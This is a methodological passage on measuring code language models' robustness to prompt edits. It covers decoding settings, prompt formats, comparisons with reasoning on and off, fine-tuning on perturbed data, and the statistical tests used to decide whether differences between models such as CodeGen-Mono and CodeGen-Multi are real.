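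Stopping rules matter most for base models. A base model may start another function after finishing the one requested, so test software often cuts the output at the next line that begins with `def`. If the model defined a helper function below the main one, the cut removes that too, and the program fails. Other software stops at the model's end-of-text token, so it depends on the setting that Salesforce had to correct for CodeGen-2B-mono.

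Instruction-tuned models usually wrap their code in an explanation, so the evaluation software has to find the program in the reply. Edited prompts can make this harder. Given a docstring full of typos, a model might begin by restating the corrected task, and software that expects code on the first line would reject a working program. Gao and colleagues reduce this risk in *TREAT* by having a language model pick out the solution when ordinary extraction fails or gives an unclear result. Evaluators can also read a sample of the failures and count how many come from extraction.

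Temperature can change the conclusion of a comparison. In *Structural Anchors and Reasoning Fragility*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2026) gave models 210 hard Python problems and asked for either code only or pseudocode followed by code. The table shows pass@1 in percent on the unedited problems.

| Model | Temperature 0.5: code only | Pseudocode first | Temperature 1.0: code only | Pseudocode first |
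|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-13B | 17.1 | 8.1 | 10.5 | 10.0 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 25.2 | 21.4 | 21.4 | 20.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 26.2 | 27.6 | 21.0 | 25.2 |

Writing pseudocode seems to reduce the number of problems CodeLlama solves by more than half at the lower temperature, but by only one at the higher temperature.

According to *An Empirical Study of Reasoning Steps in Thinking Code LLMs* (2025), most reasoning models don't let users change the temperature. A study that includes them can't use greedy decoding throughout, so it should sample several programs per prompt from every model and compare average pass rates rather than worst-case scores, which would penalise models whose output is more random. Temperature also affects comparisons with published baselines. For each CodeGen model, Nijkamp and colleagues tried three temperatures and reported the best HumanEval score, so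 a single run at one temperature will tend to score a little lower.

Numerical precision matters because hardware, software and storage formats differ in how they round the numbers inside a model. If two candidate tokens have probabilities of 0.4012 and 0.4010, a rounding difference can reverse their order. Greedy decoding then picks the other token, and the rest of the program may change. Zhang and colleagues got 42.7% from Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B with one set of generation software and 42.1% with another, a net difference of one problem, though more than one outcome may have changed. The risk is greater when someone compresses a large model to fit into memory and compares it with a small model at full precision.

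A token budget affects reasoning models most, because their reasoning usually counts towards the limit. Suppose the limit is 4,000 tokens, and a model needs 3,500 to solve the original problem but 4,500 for the version with typos. On the second version, it will run out of tokens before it writes the program, and the failure will look like fragility. This could easily happen, since Liu, Song and colleagues list longer reasoning as one of three common effects of editing a prompt. A study should report how many answers hit the limit, separately for original and edited prompts.

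Tools can hide fragility as well as create it. A model that can run its program on the examples in the docstring will catch many of the mistakes that an edited prompt causes. If another model gets only one attempt, the comparison partly reflects the difference in tool access.

### The label missing from CodeGen-Multi's prompts

CodeGen-Multi was trained on texts labelled with the name of their programming language, but HumanEval and ReCode prompts lack this label. Nijkamp and colleagues mention no such labels in CodeGen-Mono's last training stage, so their absence from the prompts may put only CodeGen-Multi at a disadvantage.

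No study seems to have measured how much this hurts CodeGen-Multi's performance. *IntelliCode Compose* (2020), which describes an earlier code-completion system, compared several ways of training one model on many languages and concluded that labels of this kind help keep the output in the right language. But it compared models trained with and without labels, which is different from testing a model without the labels it was trained with.

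In one experiment, Nijkamp and colleagues wrote 115 problems as series of plain English instructions and began each prompt with a line importing the Python library NumPy, to steer the models towards Python. At 2.7 billion parameters, Mono's pass rate was 38.7% and Multi's was 20.8%. At 16.1 billion, the rates were 47.3% and 26.3%. This suggests that Mono keeps a large lead on ordinary prompts even when the start of the prompt makes the language obvious. However, an import line is not the label that Multi trained with, and the experiment didn't test robustness.

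Someone could test this directly, with little compute, by running both 2B models on ReCode with and without the label, using the exact wording and spacing from Salesforce's training code. Testing Mono both ways would show whether any extra line at the top changes the scores. On HumanEval prompts with edited docstrings, Mono solves 20 problems under every edit and Multi solves eight. If the label raised Multi's count to nine or ten, testers could safely ignore it, but if it raised the count to 16, most of the published gap on that test would be due to the prompt.

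### The same prompt or each model's own

A study can give every model the same prompt, or give each model the prompt that its developers recommend.

Giving every model the same prompt removes differences in wording, but some models may be more familiar with that wording than others. Any one prompt may also favour a particular model by chance. Gao and colleagues therefore used three versions of each prompt, one from an existing benchmark and two paraphrases. In their tests of reviewing code and finding security flaws, Claude 3.5 Haiku ranked from 3rd to 18th, depending on the version.

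Recommended prompts are closer to what users will experience, but developers put different amounts of work into them, and one developer's prompt may contain help that another's lacks. Liu, Song and colleagues tried adding a note telling the model that the task description might contain typos or odd synonyms and that it should work out the intended meaning. On the unedited problems at temperature 0.5, the note raised Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's score from 26.2% to 32.4% when it wrote code only, and from 27.6% to 31.0% when it wrote pseudocode first. Writing pseudocode first therefore went from slightly better than writing code only to slightly worse. The note also reduced the effect of edits overall, so a model whose recommended prompt included something similar would look both stronger and more robust than its rivals.

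A team choosing a tool should use each model's recommended prompts and settings. For a study of training data within one model family, it is usually better to use the same prompt for every variant, because the variants tend to expect the same format. The CodeGen pair is an exception, so a study of it should report results with and without the language label.

Studies that compare base and instruction-tuned models should report the tuned model's results both on plain prompts and in chat. A base model hasn't learned to use a chat template, but an instruction-tuned model can usually complete a plain prompt. If the tuned model is more robust in both formats, the tuning is probably the reason. If it is more robust only in chat, the result applies to the model and template together. When both versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B completed plain prompts, the base model scored 42.7% and the tuned one 59.1%.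 Blocking placeholders raised these scores to 50.0% and 64.6%, so most of the tuned model's lead remained.

Whichever policy they follow, researchers should finalize the prompts before looking at the robustness results and apply the edits only to the task. If the edits also change the output format instructions, the test won't distinguish misunderstanding the task from replying in the wrong format.

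### What tests of reasoning models have compared

*TREAT* provides the best-known evidence that reasoning models are more robust. Its output-prediction test covers 16 models and edits the code by renaming variables, adding useless code or inserting misleading text. The table shows all seven reasoning models and three of the nine that answered directly.

| Model | Mode | Accuracy on original programs | Average drop | Drop with misleading comments |
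|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Reasoning | 99.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Reasoning | 100.0% | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reasoning | 98.1% | 2.8% | 2.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | Reasoning | 98.6% | 4.0% | 4.9% |
| o4-mini | Reasoning | 99.0% | 5.6% | 13.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Reasoning | 94.7% | 6.5% | 2.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | Reasoning | 97.6% | 12.3% | 27.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Direct | 85.6% | 6.7% | 7.9% |
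| GPT-4.1 | Direct | 78.8% | 22.9% | 30.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Direct | 72.6% | 28.3% | 31.1% |

The average drop is 4.6% for the reasoning models and 21.5% for the others. Only three of the seven reasoning models stay within the 3% that Gao and colleagues report for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Their figure of 20.0% for misleading comments also conflicts with their table, which gives 16.0% for comments and 16.5% for misleading print statements. Among the reasoning models, comments do cause the largest drop, 7.4%, mostly because of o4-mini and Qwen3-235B.

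This design doesn't separate the effect of reasoning from general ability, because every reasoning model was more accurate on the original programs than every model that answered directly. The reasoning models could also trace the program line by line before answering, while the others had to give the output straight away.

Two pairs of models come closer to a controlled comparison, but they suggest different conclusions. DeepSeek built R1 and V3 from the same base model, and R1 loses 2.8% where V3 loses 28.3%, which suggests that reasoning, or the training for it, helps a great deal. But Claude Sonnet 4 with reasoning loses almost exactly as much as the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet without it.

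Settings may also explain why two studies got different results. GPT-5's score did not drop when Gao and colleagues renamed variables and changed the program's structure, but the newer GPT-5.2 lost nearly a quarter of its score when Spiess and colleagues only renamed variables. Gao and colleagues switched reasoning on, while Spiess and colleagues kept the default settings, which may have allowed less reasoning. This explanation is only a guess, because the programs and model versions also differed. Rerunning GPT-5.2 at several levels of reasoning would test it.

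*Chain-of-Code Collapse* appears to show the opposite of *TREAT*. When its researchers added distracting constraints to medium-difficulty problems, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a strong model, fell from 92% to 24%. They describe two other models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-14B (a small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output), as staying within 5% on all tasks.

Their detailed results don't support that description. Adding up the easy, medium and hard problems gives these totals out of 100:

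| Model | Original | Story | Game | Changed examples | Distracting constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95 | 94 | 94 | 85 | 90 |
| DeepSeek-14B | 88 | 81 | 69 | 69 | 68 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 90 | 41 | 35 | 38 | 26 |

The study's overall table gives higher scores for the same tests, such as 47.89% for Claude with distracting constraints. The share of 100 problems solved must be a whole percentage, so these scores probably measure something else, perhaps the share of individual test cases passed. The study compares them with original scores that measure problems solved, which exaggerates the gains from rewriting. Llama 3.1's largest gain is 35 points in the overall table but only 12 in problems solved.

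The rewriting is also suspect. A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, rewrote the problems, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet rated how well each kind of rewrite preserved the logic. Rewrites that added distracting constraints scored only 3.8 out of 10, so many of those problems may have become different tasks. But rewrites that turned problems into stories scored 8.9, and Claude still solved fewer than half as many problems as before, while Gemini solved one fewer.

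The researchers report that some of Claude's programs were drastically incomplete. Weak reasoning could cause this, but so could a low token limit or faulty code extraction, and reading the raw replies would help identify the cause. The study compares different models, not the same model with reasoning on and off, so it can't show whether reasoning helps.

### The same model with reasoning on and off

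The clearest way to test reasoning is to run one model in two modes, which holds its training and architecture fixed. Liu, Song and colleagues came close to this by prompting models either for code only or for pseudocode before code. They edited the docstrings in seven ways and measured the relative change in pass@k. The table gives the average change for DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen2.5-Coder on two benchmarks.

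| Edit to the docstring | Code only | Pseudocode first |
|---|---|---|
| Flipped capitals | 9.7% | 12.7% |
| Swapped letters | 15.8% | 16.7% |
| Replaced letters | 14.5% | 19.7% |
| Changed word endings | 10.1% | 22.1% |
| Added synonyms | 12.5% | 8.0% |
| Synonyms in place of words | 16.3% | 6.4% to 8.0% |
| Translation and back | 10.3% | 6.4% |

(The pseudocode figure for synonyms in place of words is a misprint in the original, so the range here comes from its rank.)

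Neither mode is more robust to every kind of edit. Writing pseudocode goes with larger changes when the edits damage spelling or grammar and smaller ones when they rephrase the task. *Brittlebench* offers a possible explanation. It used a language model to grade written reasoning from 0 to 100 and found that edits to the prompt lowered the grades. It concludes that reasoning reduces the effect of an edit mainly when the edit doesn't damage the reasoning itself.

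The percentages are less precise than they look. They average the size of each change whether the score fell or rose, so random variation raises them instead of cancelling out. Some of the baselines are also very low. When it wrote only code, DeepSeek-Coder solved 22 of the 298 problems from one benchmark, so a single problem changed its result by 4.5%.

Asking for pseudocode also differs from turning on a model's own reasoning. Liu, Song and colleagues left GPT-OSS-20B out of the comparison because it reasons regardless of the prompt. They did test GPT-5-mini on unedited problems, where asking for pseudocode lowered its score from 55.2% to 49.0%. But GPT-5-mini normally reasons before it replies, so it probably wrote the pseudocode in addition to its usual reasoning. The result is therefore weak evidence of how the model would score without reasoning.

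Some newer models have a built-in switch for reasoning, but turning it off may not stop the reasoning completely. *Thinking Inertia* (2026) reports that three Qwen3 models and DeepSeek-V4-Flash keep reasoning when told not to. Its measures include how often the reasoning section is empty and how often the text before the answer contains explicit inference. A study that compares the two modes should make the same checks, because if a model still reasons in its "off" mode, the measured effect of reasoning will be too small.

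Ismailov and Asanova ran Claude Sonnet 4 with reasoning on and off, but they combine those results with two pairs that each compare two different models, such as GPT-4.1 and o4-mini. Across the three pairs, the models with reasoning passed the original tests 4.0 percentage points more often with obscure terms and 1.6 points more often with a swapped key word. The second difference could easily be chance. Neither difference is clearly a gain in robustness, because a model can pass those tests by ignoring the edit.

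Outside programming, *From Reasoning Depth to Reasoning Breadth* (2026) compares the same models with and without reasoning on problems that require linking several ideas. Reasoning improved most results, and the gains were much larger in English than in Chinese. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did slightly worse with reasoning in Chinese. The benefit was uneven under perturbation. There still seems to be no comparable test that turns a model's built-in reasoning on and off for code-writing prompts with harmless edits.

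Such a test would run each model in both modes on the same original and edited prompts, and it would need to account for how many tokens each mode uses. If reasoning takes 5,000 tokens and a direct answer takes 250, the direct mode could write 20 programs with the same number of tokens and keep one that passes the examples in the prompt. If performance still dropped less with reasoning, the larger token budget alone couldn't explain the difference. OpenAI's o3-mini offers low, medium and high reasoning effort, so a study could also check whether the drop shrinks as effort rises.

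### Fine-tuning the same model on edited prompts

The same approach works for studying later training. In *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks*, Liu, Foundjem and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 33 copies of each of six base models, giving every copy a small amount of further training. They trained one copy of each model on ordinary data and the other 32 on data with various kinds and amounts of perturbation, such as typos, synonyms and back-translation. They then tested the resulting 198 models on original and edited versions of HumanEval and MBPP.

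All 33 copies of a model start from the same weights, so differences in architecture, tokenizer or earlier training can't explain why one becomes more robust than another. The copy trained on ordinary data is needed as a control, because a gain from perturbed data might otherwise only reflect the extra training.

Fine-tuning on perturbed data usually lowered Relative Degradation, the share of the original score lost under perturbation, by about 4% to 6%. The models that were initially least robust benefited most. However, this fine-tuning also usually lowered pass@1 on unedited prompts by about 1% to 3% compared with fine-tuning on ordinary data.

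Whether that is a good trade depends on the starting score. Taking the changes as percentage points, suppose a model solves 40% of the original problems and loses 20% of that score when the prompts change. If fine-tuning on perturbed data lowers the original score by 2 points and the loss by 5 points, then

ordinary data: 40% × (1 − 0.20) = 32.0% on edited prompts

perturbed data: 38% × (1 − 0.15) = 32.3% on edited prompts

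The model is clearly more robust by this measure, but someone who types untidy prompts would barely notice the difference. With the same changes, the score on edited prompts would fall from 16.0% to 15.3% for a model that started at 20%, and rise from 48.0% to 49.3% for one that started at 60%.

The training and test edits also come from the same three levels (characters, words and sentences), so some of the improvement may come from practice with those particular edits. Fine-tuning a model on typos alone and testing it on rephrased tasks could show whether this is so. Fine-tuning could also help answer the question about programming languages, if copies of one base model were trained on equal amounts of either Python or mixed-language code. This would hold the starting weights and the amount of added training fixed, but it would only measure the effect of the fine-tuning.

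## Deciding whether a difference in robustness is real

Two models can get different robustness scores by chance, even when their prompts, settings and training budgets match. Before explaining a difference, it helps to check that it would probably appear again in a repeat of the study.

### Four sources of variation

| Source | What could have been different | How to measure its effect |
|---|---|---|
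| Problems | The benchmark could have contained other problems of the same kind | Look at how much results vary from problem to problem |
| Edits | The random typos could have fallen on other letters | Generate new edits with new random seeds |
| Sampling | The model could have written another program from the same prompt | Generate several programs per prompt |
| Training run | The model could have started from other random weights or processed its data in another order | Train the model again |

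*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats a benchmark's questions as a random sample from a larger imaginary set. This assumption is reasonable for HumanEval, even though its 164 problems weren't drawn at random, because few people care about those problems for their own sake. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Sida Wang, 2025; not the Wang who is first author of ReCode) gives a simple example in which two models answer 100 true-or-false questions, and one gets 50 right and the other 52. Even if each model always gives the same answers, the difference means little, because a new set of 100 questions would typically change each score by about 5.

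In their 2025 robustness study, Liu and colleagues ran two of their six models three times, got identical results, and concluded that the other models didn't need repeat runs. But a deterministic program should give identical results when it runs the same model on the same prompts. The repeats showed that the software was stable and that sampling played no part, but not how the scores would change with other problems or a retrained model. Liu and colleagues also tried four random seeds and saw no significant differences. This may mean that the choice of random edits mattered little, but they give no figures.

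Three runs in one laboratory agreed perfectly, but a second laboratory got different results with the same model and the same kind of edit. When Liu and colleagues translated HumanEval docstrings into another language and back, CodeGen-2B-mono solved 41 problems both before and after. In ReCode, Wang and colleagues found that the number solved fell from 38 to 35, which is six fewer than Liu and colleagues found on the edited prompts. Liu and colleagues suggest that dataset versions, tokenizers or decoding may explain the discrepancy.

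Greedy decoding removes the variation from sampling, but it doesn't necessarily make a score more precise. Miller imagines a true-or-false test on which the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. If the model always gives its likelier answer, it gets each question either always right or always wrong, and the variance between questions triples from 1/12 to 1/4. Sampling one answer per question gives the same total variance, and averaging four sampled answers per question would halve it. Miller therefore advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise.

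### The margin of error in ReCode's results

On HumanEval docstrings, CodeGen-16B-mono goes from 50 solved problems to 21, a Robust Drop of 58%, and CodeGen-16B-multi goes from 32 to 16, a drop of 50%. Treating the two drops as independent proportions gives a 95% margin of error of

1.96 × √(0.58 × 0.42 / 50 + 0.50 × 0.50 / 32) ≈ 0.22

Mono's drop is 8 percentage points larger than multi's, with a margin of error of 22 points. Mono's true drop could therefore be anywhere from 14 points smaller than multi's to 30 points larger, so we can't tell from this result which model is more robust.

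The calculation is approximate. It doesn't account for both models attempting the same problems, which probably makes the margin too wide. It also treats the net loss as a simple count of failures among the solved problems, although Robust Pass can include problems that the model originally failed. The figure of 1.96 comes from the normal curve, which is only a rough guide with 32 problems. The margin covers only the uncertainty from the choice of problems, so new random edits or a new training run would add more.

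A study would need about 600 solved problems per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 8 points. CodeGen-16B-multi solves a fifth of the problems in HumanEval, so it would have to be tested on roughly 3,000 problems of similar difficulty to solve that many.

The wide margin doesn't show that the two models are equally robust either. To show that, researchers must decide in advance what difference would be too small to matter, say 5 points, and then find that the whole interval lies within 5 points of zero. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses equivalence tests of this kind.

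The difference is much clearer on MBPP. Under docstring edits, CodeGen-16B-mono has a Robust Pass of about 159 problems out of 974 and CodeGen-16B-multi has about 44, a gap of 11.8 points with a margin of 2.7. The Robust Drop is 60% for mono and 81% for multi, a gap of 21 points with a margin of 7. The choice of problems is very unlikely to explain gaps this large.

### Comparing models problem by problem

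When two models attempt the same problems, comparing them on each problem is better than comparing their totals. The only evidence about which model is better comes from the problems that one solves and the other fails, since both will solve some easy problems and fail some hard ones.

Here is an invented result for models A and B on 164 problems. "Solves" means that the model solves every perturbed version.

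| | B solves | B fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A solves | 30 | 18 | 48 |
| A fails | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 36 | 128 | 164 |

McNemar's test uses only the 24 problems on which the models differ. If the models were equally good, each would be as likely as the other to win any of these problems, like a coin toss. A wins 18 and B wins 6. The chance of a split at least this uneven, in either direction, is

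2 × [C(24, 0) + C(24, 1) + … + C(24, 6)] / 2²⁴ ≈ 0.023

The p-value is below the usual threshold of 0.05, so the difference counts as statistically significant. A leads by 7.3 percentage points, with a paired margin of error of 5.7 points. Someone with only the totals, 48 and 36, would calculate a margin of 9.4 points and conclude that the lead could easily be chance.

Totals are sometimes enough to show whether a difference is significant, without the problem-level results. On HumanEval docstrings, the best case for CodeGen-16B-mono is that it solves all 16 of the problems multi solves, plus five more. The p-value would then be 2 × 0.5⁵, or 0.06, and any other arrangement would make it larger, so even mono's lead in Robust Pass can't be significant on that test. On MBPP, the worst case for mono is that the two models have no solved problems in common. The 203 problems would then split 159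 to 44 in mono's favor, and the p-value would still be less than one in a billion.

Pairing works even better when the model writes many programs per prompt. For two typical models that each solve about half of HumanEval, Sida Wang calculates the smallest difference that would be significant:

| Method | Difference needed |
|---|---|
| Compare totals, one program per prompt | 11 points |
| Compare totals, average over many programs | 8 points |
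| Compare problem by problem, one program per prompt | 8 points |
| Compare problem by problem, average over many programs | 2 to 4 points |

These figures are for ordinary pass rates, not worst-case scores. Sida Wang also warns that with enough programs, even a steady lead of 61% to 60% becomes statistically significant, so a study needs a separate standard for how large a difference must be to matter.

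Ahmed and Devanbu (2022), in *Multilingual training for Software Engineering*, give an example of a statistically significant but tiny difference. They trained a model to summarise Python code, then repeated the training with generic placeholders in place of all keywords, operators and separators. The score for overlap with reference summaries fell from 18.25 to 18.10, with a p-value below 0.001. When they replaced the names of variables and functions instead, the score fell to 11.68. Both falls are statistically significant, but only the second matters much. Ahmed and Devanbu show this by reporting effect sizes, 0.010 and 0.288, beside the p-values.

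McNemar's test works for Robust Pass but not for Robust Drop, because each model's drop has a different denominator. The bootstrap can handle both:

1. Draw 164 problems at random from the benchmark's 164, putting each one back after drawing it. Some problems will appear twice or more and others not at all.
2. For each problem drawn, take all the results for both models, on the original prompt and on every perturbed version.
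3. Calculate both models' Robust Drops and the difference between them.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the differences is the confidence interval.

Resampling should keep all the versions of a problem together. ReCode has 38 docstring prompts for each HumanEval problem, or 6,232 in all, but a model that can't solve a problem will probably fail all 38. Treating the prompts as independent could make the margin of error up to six times too narrow. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* resamples whole questions for the same reason. Drawing the versions separately would also distort worst-case scores. Five random draws from five versions include only 3.4 different versions on average, so the test would be easier and Robust Pass would be too high.

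This bootstrap keeps the edits fixed. To measure how much the choice of edits affects the result, researchers can generate several complete sets of edits and repeat the comparison with each. They can also compare a model with itself, using two sets of sampled programs. If the method often finds a significant difference between the two sets, something is wrong with the method. The Python library *evalci* (2026) supports paired and clustered comparisons of this kind, so researchers don't have to write the statistical code themselves.

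### Allowing for unequal nominal scores

A significant difference in Robust Drop may still be due to ability, because the stronger model's drop includes harder problems. *Prompt Stability in Code LLMs* (2025) compared 14 models, found no significant negative correlation between performance and stability, and interpreted this as a sign that the two are largely separate. But with 14 models, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.53 to be significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate one. Adjusting for ability is safer, and there are three common ways to do it.

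**Using only the problems that both models solve** gives them the same starting set but biases the comparison against the weaker model. Suppose that, on every attempt, a strong model has a 90% chance of solving each of 100 problems, a weak model has a 50% chance, and the edits have no effect. Both models will solve about 45 of the problems from the original prompts. On one edited version of those 45, the strong model will solve about 40 and the weak model about 22, which are drops of about 10% and 50%. The weak model's drop is larger only because its original successes on those problems depended more on luck. The same can happen with greedy decoding if a model's success depends on incidental details of the original wording.

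One solution is to use one set of results to choose the shared problems and another, such as a second run or a harmless rewording, to measure the baseline. In this example, the weak model would also solve only about 22 of the 45 on the second run, so its measured drop would be zero. The sample would still lean towards easy problems and be small. For example, CodeGen-16B-mono and CodeGen-16B-multi can share at most 32 solved problems on HumanEval.

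**Compare the models within levels of difficulty.** In this invented example, both models lose 20% of the easy problems they solved and 60% of the hard ones:

| Model | Easy: solved | Lost | Hard: solved | Lost | Overall drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 60 | 12 | 40 | 24 | 36% |
| Weak | 55 | 11 | 5 | 3 | 23% |

The strong model looks more fragile overall only because it solved more hard problems. When easy and hard problems have equal weight, the drop is 40% for both models.

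The result depends on how problems are labelled as hard. If researchers use the results of the two models under test, they select for luck again. Using other models avoids this, but if those models were trained mostly on Python, problems that are easy for them may also be easy for a Python specialist. Human labels don't always match how often models solve the problems. In *Chain-of-Code Collapse*, Claude 3 Haiku solved 41% of the hard problems but 32% of the medium ones. DeepSeek-Coder-33B solved two of the 17 hard problems, which is too few to usefully estimate a drop in its accuracy.

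Researchers can compare models at equal nominal scores by taking an early checkpoint (a copy saved during training) of the stronger model that scores the same as the finished weaker one. However, the early checkpoint has had less training, and its learning rate was probably still high. If researchers choose it by its score on the test benchmark, they may also pick one that was lucky on those problems, so they should match scores on a separate set. Even with equal scores, the two models may solve different problems.

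This method is especially unsuitable for the CodeGen pair. CodeGen-Mono began as CodeGen-Multi, so a Mono checkpoint with the same score as Multi would probably come from very early in the Python stage and be almost the same model.

Another way to match scores is to compare models of different sizes. When the prompt includes half the solution, CodeGen-2B-mono solves 66 HumanEval problems and CodeGen-16B-multi solves 64. Layout edits reduce these to 44 and 38, drops of 33% and 41%. The mono model does slightly better despite being about a sixth of the size, but the 7-point gap is well within the margin of error of about 17 points. The models differ in training length as well as size.

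### Many edits and many models

Liu and colleagues' six models form 15 pairs, so comparing every pair under all 34 kinds of edit would take 510 tests per benchmark. With a significance threshold of 0.05, about 25 would be significant even if all the models were equally robust.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. Holm's method is a little less strict and gives the same protection. Suppose a study tests four categories of edit and gets p-values of 0.004, 0.015, 0.03 and 0.20. Bonferroni compares each with 0.05 / 4, or 0.0125, and only the first passes. Holm's method compares the smallest with 0.05 / 4, the next with 0.05 / 3 and the next with 0.05 / 2, and stops at the first failure. The first two pass, and the third fails because 0.03 is above 0.025.

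Choosing one main comparison before looking at the results, such as the difference in Robust Drop over all docstring edits, helps even more. That comparison needs no correction for multiple testing, and the researchers can report the others as exploratory.

Liu and colleagues applied a Bonferroni correction to p-values from the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, a paired test that accounts for the size of each difference. They multiplied each p-value by 15, which matches the number of model pairs. Three of the corrected values for task-description edits are above 1, the largest being 10.17. Probabilities can't exceed 1, so these should be reported as 1.

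A more serious problem is that the test apparently counted each kind of edit as an independent observation. The study has 17 edits to task descriptions, and the smallest p-value in its table, 0.0000153, is exactly what this test gives when all 17 differences favour the same model. But all 17 edits were applied to the same problems, and a model with a higher nominal score will usually have a higher Robust Pass under nearly every edit. The small p-values may therefore show only that some models solve more problems.

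ReCode's 24 comparisons of CodeGen-mono with CodeGen-multi also provide much less evidence than 24 separate studies would, because they come from three pairs of models and two sets of problems.

When comparing more than two language models, a single statistical model can replace many separate tests. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, estimates one effect for each language model and allows for some questions being harder than others. With two language models, this gives the same answer as Miller's paired method. Mandujano Reyes applied it to six language models on 1,497 questions and concluded that claims about their ranking need both pairing and a correction for multiple comparisons.

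*Brittlebench* ranked six open-weight models before and after each kind of prompt edit, mostly on multiple-choice tests. A single edit changed the order in 63% of cases. Some of these changes may not reflect real differences in robustness, because two nearly equal models can swap places by chance. *Brittlebench* also estimates that edits account for about half of the variance in correct and incorrect answers for most open-weight models. It ran each prompt only once, so that share includes any variation from sampling.

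*Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* reports that coding agents fixed fewer software bugs after perturbation in 13 of 16 combinations of model, agent software and benchmark. The models' ranking by bugs fixed stayed the same in three of four comparisons, and in the fourth, two models that had started only 0.2 points apart swapped places. Their ranking by robustness changed much more. One likely reason is that each drop is the difference between two uncertain scores, and the models' drops may be closer together than their scores. A robustness ranking therefore needs more data than an ordinary leaderboard to be equally reliable.

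### Variation between training runs

All these tests compare two particular sets of weights. Even if they show that CodeGen-16B-mono solves more MBPP problems than CodeGen-16B-multi under edits, training both models again in the same way might not give the same result. Two training runs that differ only in their random seed would produce models with somewhat different scores, and one run per variant isn't enough to measure how large that difference usually is.

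Testing more problems doesn't rule out differences caused by the training seed. Sida Wang compared pairs of models that differed only in that seed. On one question-answering benchmark, more pairs differed significantly than chance would predict, while on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, fewer did. A paired test can therefore correctly find a difference between two models when the seed is the only cause.

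Most evidence on training seeds comes from general language models, and it suggests that average scores are fairly stable while individual tests vary more:

- *PolyPythias* (2025) describes ten training runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Training was highly consistent overall, but a few runs were outliers.
- *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tested whether training first on an artificial language improves a 3-billion-parameter model. With three seeds, the average gain was 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points. On a grammar test, the effect ranged from −0.3 to +0.9, so a study with one seed could have reported either a small loss or a small gain.
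- *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) took a 1.6-billion-parameter model at 90% of its training and finished it three times on different data. The average scores were 55.7%, 55.5% and 55.6%, but one test ranged from 63.1% to 64.8%. The three models shared most of their training, so fully separate runs might differ more.
- *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) fine-tuned models with five seeds. On the least stable task, the variance in accuracy was 18.2, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points.

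None of these studies measured the robustness of code models, so they give only a rough idea of how much seeds matter here. The 11.8-point gap in Robust Pass between the 16B CodeGen models on MBPP is large compared with any of these variations, and retraining probably wouldn't reverse it. Retraining could more easily reverse Athiwaratkun and colleagues' 1.6-point difference in average drop.

The three sizes of CodeGen add a little evidence, because each mono-multi pair comes from separate training runs, and all three pairs favour mono on Robust Pass. But even if the type of training made no difference, all three pairs would favour the same variant a quarter of the time. A simple count of wins would need at least six pairs, all favouring the same variant, to reach a p-value below 0.05.

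Taking the size of the differences into account can reduce the number of runs needed. Suppose three pairs of training runs give differences in Robust Drop of 5, 8 and 11 points. The mean is 8, and the 95% interval, allowing for the small number of pairs, runs from about 0.5 to 15.5. Three pairs can be enough to show that an effect exists if the runs agree fairly well, but not to estimate its size precisely.

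*Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) shows how to plan such an experiment. The researchers trained three architectures with the same six seeds. For each seed, all three models processed the same text in the same order, so data order does not differ within each set of three. The 18 models have only 130 to 169 million parameters each, which limited the compute needed for training. The researchers measured the probabilities the models gave to English words, but the same design would work for comparing code models' robustness.
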